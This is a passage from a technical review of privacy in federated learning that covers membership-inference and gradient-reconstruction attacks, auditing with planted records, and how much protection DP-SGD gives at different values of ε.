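where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. They set p at 10% and require a precision of 95%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's average true positive rate of 4% gives a precision of 82%, so the attack fails the test. But any true positive rate above 17.1% passes. The planted records pass under all five heuristic defences, and they fail under DP-SGD at medium and high accuracy. The same standard of reliability therefore gives opposite answers for the average record and the most exposed one. (If only 1% of candidates are members, even a perfect true positive rate gives a precision of 91%, and the attacker would need fewer false alarms.)

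The objection that these attacks require too much computation is stronger. Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, and Aerni and colleagues used 63 for each victim. That would deter many outsiders, but it would deter the operator of a federated server less, since the operator already trains models and can reuse the same shadow models for every target.

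The proposed condition on disclosure seems too strict. It requires inferences about a person to be unequivocal, so the training data must cover a whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in the data. An inference can harm someone without being certain. If an employer is 82% sure that someone attended an addiction clinic, that person can deny it but may still lose the job.

An operator can use the average to estimate how many people an attack would expose, which anyone planning for a breach needs to know. If an attack identifies 4% of 25,000 members, it exposes about 1,000 people. But the operator can't tell from the average whether everyone faces a 4% risk or the same 1,000 people are exposed every time.

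The usual figures can be wrong even as measures of average risk. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that applying one threshold to the pooled scores of all records gives different records different false positive rates, perhaps 0.2% for one and zero for another. In their tests, pooling overstated the average risk. They recommend rescaling each record's scores by its own mean and spread before pooling.

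Jälkö and colleagues also found that shadow models are too similar when they all draw half their data from the same pool. This roughly halves the variance that comes from the choice of data. If that is the only source of variance, an attack that should rank a member above a non-member 84% of the time appears to do so 92% of the time. The same bias may have raised some of Aerni and colleagues' figures, but it probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap between defences.

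An operator who knows which records are exposed could protect them more than others. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, use LiRA to score each record's exposure, then give the exposed records less weight in the gradient and add noise. They report at least a tenfold reduction in risk on CIFAR-10 with no significant loss of accuracy. They don't clip gradients, so there is no formal guarantee. They also cite earlier work in which removing the most exposed records left others newly exposed, so an operator would have to rescore every record afterwards.

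### Planting updates in federated learning

Auditors can plant whole updates as well as records. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a paper on auditing from a single training run, describes an earlier federated method that compares planted directions with the noisy gradient. Its own method adds up the evidence from all the planted records throughout training and models the total as a normal distribution.

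In a simple version of this test, one client sends a random vector c of length 1 in a model with a million weights, and the auditor takes the inner product of c with the sum of all the updates. Random directions in a million dimensions are almost at right angles, so if the other updates add up to a vector of length 10, they change the result by only about 0.01. The inner product is therefore close to 1 if c is present and close to 0 if it's absent, so plain averaging fails the audit. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 is added to every entry, the result varies by about that much, and the auditor can hardly detect a difference of 1.

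Sending only signs fails too. If 100 clients send signs, the planted client adds 1,000,000 to the inner product between its own signs and the sum. The other 99 clients together typically change the result by at most about 99,000, even if they all send the same signs.

The amount of leakage an audit finds depends on the records the auditor plants in the training data. *Beyond Membership* (2025) recounts that the first audit of DP-SGD, in 2019, found far less leakage than the theory allows, while a 2021 audit with worst-case datasets found nearly the maximum. Planting many records, or canaries, at once reduces the number of training runs needed, but the canaries can interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to solve this problem by designing better canaries.

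### What image scores miss

Membership tests don't measure how much of a picture an attacker recovers, so evaluations of gradient inversion also need a score for the reconstructed images. The usual scores agree least when reconstructions are poor, which is when a defence seems to be working. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between structural similarity (SSIM) and peak signal-to-noise ratio of 0.993 without low-quality reconstructions, but only 0.429 with them.

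A reconstruction that scores poorly can also be a serious leak. Yue and colleagues extended their attack to recover an image's meaning instead of its exact pixels. For each blurry reconstruction, they searched the output of BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic photographs of a chosen class, for the closest picture. One private photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog facing the camera on dark grass. The search began with a dog of the same breed running in daylight, then gradually changed the dog's pose and turned the scene to night.

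To score the results, Yue and colleagues had a classifier tag both pictures with objects, colours, seasons and so on. They divided the number of shared tags by the number of distinct tags across the two pictures, so 12 shared tags out of 20 would score 0.6.

| Private image | SSIM, first reconstruction | SSIM, after the search | Tag overlap, first reconstruction | Tag overlap, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
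| Dog | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The search made every SSIM score worse and every tag score better. The attacker already knew the class, such as the breed of dog, but random pictures of the same class had a tag overlap of only 0.25, so any overlap above that must have come from the update. These are only four examples, and the attack worked poorly on crowded scenes and didn't reveal the identity of faces. Yue and colleagues offer tag overlap as a supplement to the usual scores.

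A clear picture can make a leak look worse than it is. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an attack on sketches matched the client's update almost perfectly and produced a neat triangle, but the client's drawing, labelled "triangle", was a diagonal stroke. The attack had recovered the label and a typical shape. The average SSIM was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for mismatched pairs, so the reconstructed images contained only a little information about the actual drawings.

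Average errors should also be compared with the error from blind guessing. *PRIVEE* (2025) presents a defence for organisations that hold different facts about the same people. On MNIST, the defence raised the attacker's mean squared error on private confidence scores to about 22, while differentially private noise gave errors between 0.42 and 0.73 across the datasets. If the true scores are probabilities, an attacker who always guesses 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. Both defences made this attack worse than a blind guess, so PRIVEE's higher error isn't evidence that it gives more privacy.

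### What a sound evaluation contains

A sound evaluation of a gradient transformation needs at least the following:

1. An attacker who has everything the server has, including the transformation's code and every update from every round, and an attack that works when the defence is off.
2. Attacks built for the transformation and tuned again for each setting. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks on finished face-recognition models, found that simple changes to the attack's optimisation raised measured leakage by between 1.16 and 6.59 times.
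3. Planted records, or planted clients if the client is the protected unit, that suit the transformation. For top-k pruning, these might be mislabelled records with unusually large gradients.
4. Results for the most exposed records as well as the average, with enough non-members to measure a low false positive rate.
5. For images, a score for meaning as well as pixels, and a comparison with what the attacker could produce from the label alone.
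6. DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy, even if its ε is too large to guarantee much.

Such an evaluation can prove that a transformation leaks. For example, a true positive rate of 28.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% means that ε is at least about 5.6, ignoring δ and sampling error. A low score doesn't prove that the transformation is private, because a better attack or a better choice of planted records could always raise it.

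## Does differential privacy protect at the noise levels people use?

A proof can put an upper limit on leakage, which no experiment can do, but the limit is only useful if it is low. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that under differential privacy a small ε reduces accuracy too much and a large ε guarantees nothing meaningful, so the operator still has to test for leaks afterwards. A formal guarantee was attractive mainly because it would make such tests unnecessary.

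### What strong guarantees cost

There is good evidence that small values of ε make models perform much worse. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, which defends differential privacy, reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet, while a fully private one with ε = 8 reaches 39.2%. Private language models with ε = 2 tend to be about five years behind ordinary ones.

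Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less if the model has already been trained on public data. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues trained three networks to tell photographs of hot dogs from those of other food. They trained the first from scratch. The other two had already been trained on large image collections, so only the final layer needed training.

| Network | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 25 | ε = 50 |
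|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, from scratch | 58.4% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | 88.6% | 84.4% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| DINOv2, pre-trained | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the small network hardly learned the task, and we can conclude little from its figures. DINOv2 lost less than one percentage point at ε = 8. Cyffers warns that results like this can make differential privacy look better than it is, because public pre-training data often overlap with the supposedly private data. If someone's photograph is in both, an ε guarantee that covers only the second stage of training does not protect them.

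In federated learning, the accuracy lost to noise also depends on how well clients can share the noise. Secure aggregation lets each client add only a fraction of the total, but this was hard to combine with record-level protection when clients take several local steps. One record can affect every step, so after S steps with clipping norm C it can change the client's update by up to S · C (ignoring the learning rate). Ten local steps therefore seemed to require ten times the sensitivity. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) proved that, under some assumptions, clients can account for each local step separately and still benefit from everyone's noise, despite communicating only once per round. With a limited number of rounds, this raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing and by about 4 on CIFAR-10 and on census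 data, without changing the training algorithm.

In *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) divided the clients into zones and added noise to each zone's total. Accuracy came very close to what a trusted central server achieves.

None of this helps much when there are very few records. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack on models trained on tiny datasets. For handwritten digits, stopping the attack required an ε of at most about 7.2 with 10 training images and 6.0 with 40, and the models became much less accurate. The attacker in these tests was far weaker than the one differential privacy assumes.

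### What ε = 8 guarantees

Researchers often call privacy protection strong when ε is at most 1, reasonable when it is at most 10, and weak when it is higher. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that the second and third categories rest on common practice and the results of known attacks, not on the guarantee itself. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) criticises the choice of ε as seemingly arbitrary and cites a warning from the developers of differential privacy that large values can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

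At ε = 8, the definition alone allows an attacker to guess correctly 99.97% of the time whether a record was in the data. Gaussian noise protects more than the definition requires. A single release with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 needs noise of about 0.6 times the sensitivity. With that much noise, the best possible attacker is right about 80% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, detects a member about 8% of the time.

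The two figures differ because an (ε, δ) pair records only one point on the trade-off between false positives and missed members, while Gaussian noise limits the attacker at every point. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole trade-off curve to prove tighter limits on several kinds of attack.

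Still, a limit of 80% gives little protection to someone whose presence in the data would reveal that they were a patient at an addiction clinic. At ε = 50, the same calculation gives a limit above 99.9%. The critics are right that a large ε guarantees very little about hiding membership.

### An attack that got through the noise

Li and colleagues found that weak differential privacy can pass a test for the wrong reason. Only DP-SGD passed their test of gender inference from census records. For DP-SGD, they clipped each gradient to length 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which they report as ε = 96.9 per step. Before inferring gender, their attacker kept only the largest of every three neighbouring entries in the gradient.

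The attacker then tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and kept only 50 of these directions.

| Reported ε per step | How the attacker shortens the gradient | Correct guesses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Keeps the largest of each three entries | 57% | 0.00 |
| 96.9 | PCA | 94% | 0.82 |
| 6.46 | PCA | 70% | 0.06 |

PCA probably works because it adds up many small signals. Suppose gender shifts 10,000 entries by 0.01 each. Noise of 0.1 hides the shift in any single entry. But the combined shift has length 0.01 · √10,000 = 1, while the noise along its direction is still only 0.1. Raising the noise to 1.5, as Li and colleagues did in the last row, makes it larger than the combined shift.

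The reported values of ε are unreliable. They come from the classical formula for Gaussian noise, which is valid only for ε below 1:

ε = 2 · √(2 ln(1.25 / 0.00001)) / 0.1 ≈ 96.9

Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the formula with that restriction, but *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) documents many studies that used it outside its range, with too little noise for the guarantee they stated. With a sensitivity of 2, an exact calculation gives an ε of about 284 for noise of 0.1 and about 6.1 for noise of 1.5. In the second case, the formula happens to overestimate ε slightly.

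As written, Li and colleagues' algorithm adds separate noise to each record's gradient. If their code did the same, a batch of 16 would contain four times as much noise in total, and the ε at the weaker setting would be about 33. All of these figures are for a single step, and the total ε grows over training. It is safest to treat the weaker setting as having almost no formal guarantee.

### Photographs from noisy updates

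Yue and colleagues took the attack they had used on rounded and pruned updates and tried it on FedCDP, a defence that clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. When the noise was as strong as the clipped gradient (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), they reconstructed most of the structure of the photographs. At −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the gradient, some structure was still visible, although the model had lost much of its accuracy. They concluded that differential privacy may not protect the content of images.

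The ε values in their paper need correcting before anyone can interpret this. The paper pairs signal-to-noise ratios of −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0 decibels with ε values of 108.0, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0, in that order. This gives the noisiest updates the weakest guarantee, which is impossible if nothing else changes, so one of the lists is almost certainly backwards. Each 5-decibel step toward more noise multiplies the noise by 1.78, and when ε is small, ε should fall by roughly the same factor. The drop from 1.9 to 1.0 fits this pattern, so those two values probably belong to the two noisiest settings.

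If so, the clear reconstructions at 0 decibels came from updates with ε = 108, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At 0 decibels, the total noise is as strong as the gradient, but it is spread over every entry. For a gradient of length 1 with a million entries, the noise is 0.001 per entry, whereas a single release with ε = 0.5 needs 9.7 per entry.

The faint structure at −20 decibels is harder to explain. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, an attack can recover a recognisable copy of a record at most 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. So either the attacker could have guessed the structure without the photograph, or the stated ε doesn't cover everything the server saw. Guessing is plausible because the attacker knew the labels and cleaned up the images with a network trained on public photographs.

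By contrast, when Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tried to reconstruct handwritten digits at a representative setting such as ε = 8, they recovered only noise. They used an old matching attack that often failed to converge in other tests too, so this is only weak evidence that better attackers would fail.

The PDP-SGD variant adds a penalty to the loss. This penalty is a fixed function of the weights and the data, with no random noise, so it cannot guarantee differential privacy. They attribute that guarantee to it and interpret the variant's failure as a gap between the theory and practice of differential privacy.

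### What differential privacy does not promise

An attack can succeed without violating differential privacy. All 16 records in each of Li and colleagues' batches shared the trait that the attacker wanted to infer, so changing the trait would mean changing all 16. Record-level differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record. Even with a strong ε of 0.5 per record and δ = 0, the guarantee for 16 records is only ε = 8. More noise did weaken the attack, but the record-level guarantee did not imply that it would.

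The same applies to anything that all of a client's records have in common. If a phone trains on 500 recordings of its owner, record-level protection can hide whether any one recording was used, but the owner's voice is in all of them. Client-level protection protects the voice, but doesn't hide what the clients have in common. If they all speak the same regional dialect, the server can learn which one.

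The privacy guarantee itself may not hold if a programmer clips the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, or calculates ε with a formula outside the range where it is valid. The operator then has to correct the code or the calculation. If the protected unit is too small, the operator has to choose a larger one and accept more noise, even if the code is correct.

### Recovering a record is harder than detecting it

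Large values of ε look better when the attacker wants to recover a whole record. Cyffers illustrates this with a survey that asks people to choose one of 3,790 emoji. Each person gives their true choice with probability

e^ε / (3,789 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ε = ln 3, the value in the coin-flip survey, 99.92% of the answers are false. To get a true answer 75% of the time, as in a yes-or-no survey with the same ε, the researchers would need ε ≈ 9.3. An ε that reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question may therefore reveal little about a choice among thousands.

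A photograph has far more possibilities than a list of emoji. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, worked out how much privacy loss an attacker needs to reconstruct one. They measure the loss by ρ, which for a single Gaussian release is the squared sensitivity divided by twice the noise variance. If a record consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, their general bound becomes

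error of the attack / error of a blind guess ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where both errors are mean squared errors. The bound holds even if the attacker knows every other record, provided the target is independent of them. The table shows the smallest possible error as a share of the error from guessing. The values of ε are for δ = 0.00001.

| Independent numbers in the record | ε = 8 (ρ = 1.05) | ε = 50 (ρ = 20) | ε = 168 (ρ = 100) |
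|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
| 200 | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 3,072 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.7% |

The last row matches the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, but those values are not independent. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that if the data lie in a space of only s dimensions, the danger begins when ρ is around s. An operator who counts pixel values instead will therefore overestimate the protection.

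To show that the threshold is real, they also designed an attack on linear regression with noise added to the finished weights. At the exact solution, the gradients of all the records and the penalty term add up to zero, so an attacker who knows the other records can add up their gradients and that of the penalty term to get a vector that points along the missing record. Noise in the weights blurs this direction, but the attacker can recover it once ρ is much larger than d, under fairly natural conditions on the training settings. This is the same subtraction attack as before, with a proof of how much noise it can tolerate. The proof covers linear regression, and neural networks may behave differently.

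Bourne and Allison calculated limits for real images and DP-SGD, against an attacker who sees every noisy update. They combine three things:

1. an upper limit on how many bits the updates reveal about one record, which depends only on the sampling rate and the noise multiplier;
2. an estimate of how uncertain the attacker is before seeing any updates, taken from a sample of similar images;
3. a result from the theory of lossy compression, which gives the smallest error possible when someone describes an uncertain image with a given number of bits.

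A classifier trained with ε = 16 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reached 96.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below the version without privacy. The root-mean-square error of any reconstruction had to be at least 51% of the error from submitting the average image, or at least 59% when error was measured with LPIPS, the score that approximates human judgement. At ε = 8, the minimum root-mean-square error was between 68% and 75% of the average image's error on all four image datasets tested.

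These results are strong for an ε that most people would call weak. But the bound is an average over the whole population, so the error for an unusual photograph can be lower. It's also unclear whether half the error of an average face is enough to stop someone recognising the person. A doctor who wants to protect every patient can't rely on this bound as she could on a small ε.

In earlier work on medical imaging, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) similarly reports budgets of 1,000 or more at which the theoretical risk of reconstruction remained close to that for random noise. Such a budget would give no useful guarantee about whether a patient was in the dataset, but it could be reasonable if everyone already knows that the hospital used all its scans and only their contents are secret.

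### Weak differential privacy or a transformation?

Cyffers argues that complaints about choosing ε push operators towards methods with no guarantee. Even with a large ε, DP-SGD has advantages over those methods. Its noise is independent of the data and covers every entry of the update, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can't simply undo it. Its clipping bound also applies to the most unusual record. In Aerni and colleagues' tests on planted records, DP-SGD leaked less than other defences of similar accuracy, even at values of ε that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues put well above 1,000.

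A tighter accounting method can lower the ε calculated for an old training run, so an operator who recorded the clipping bound, noise and sampling rate can recalculate the guarantee years later. Better attacks can only raise the measured leakage of a transformed update.

A small amount of noise can still leave updates open to attack. Learning to Invert recovered images better from updates with Gaussian noise than from pruned ones, and PCA defeated DP-SGD at a large ε. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez are therefore right that a weak guarantee doesn't remove the need for testing. The operator should test noisy updates against attacks as carefully as transformed ones, and report ε together with δ and the protected unit.

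Rounding or pruning the update after adding the noise can make sense, because it saves bandwidth and leaves the differential privacy guarantee intact. The transformation may also stop some attacks, but the operator shouldn't reduce the noise because of that.

Reducing the number of trainable weights before adding noise can help accuracy too, if the choice of weights doesn't depend on the private data. Cutting a million weights to 10,000 leaves the noise in each entry unchanged but makes the noise vector ten times shorter. Training only the final layer of a public model reduces the number of weights in this way, which may partly explain why DINOv2 lost so little accuracy. Choosing the largest gradient entries before adding noise is not safe, because their positions can reveal something about the records.

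For a phone company with millions of users and a good public model, client-level DP-SGD followed by rounding is a sensible design. A clinic with 40 patients has no comparably good option. Enough noise to protect the patients may ruin the clinic's contribution to the model, and pruning its updates instead would give them no privacy guarantee, so it may be better for the clinic not to send updates.
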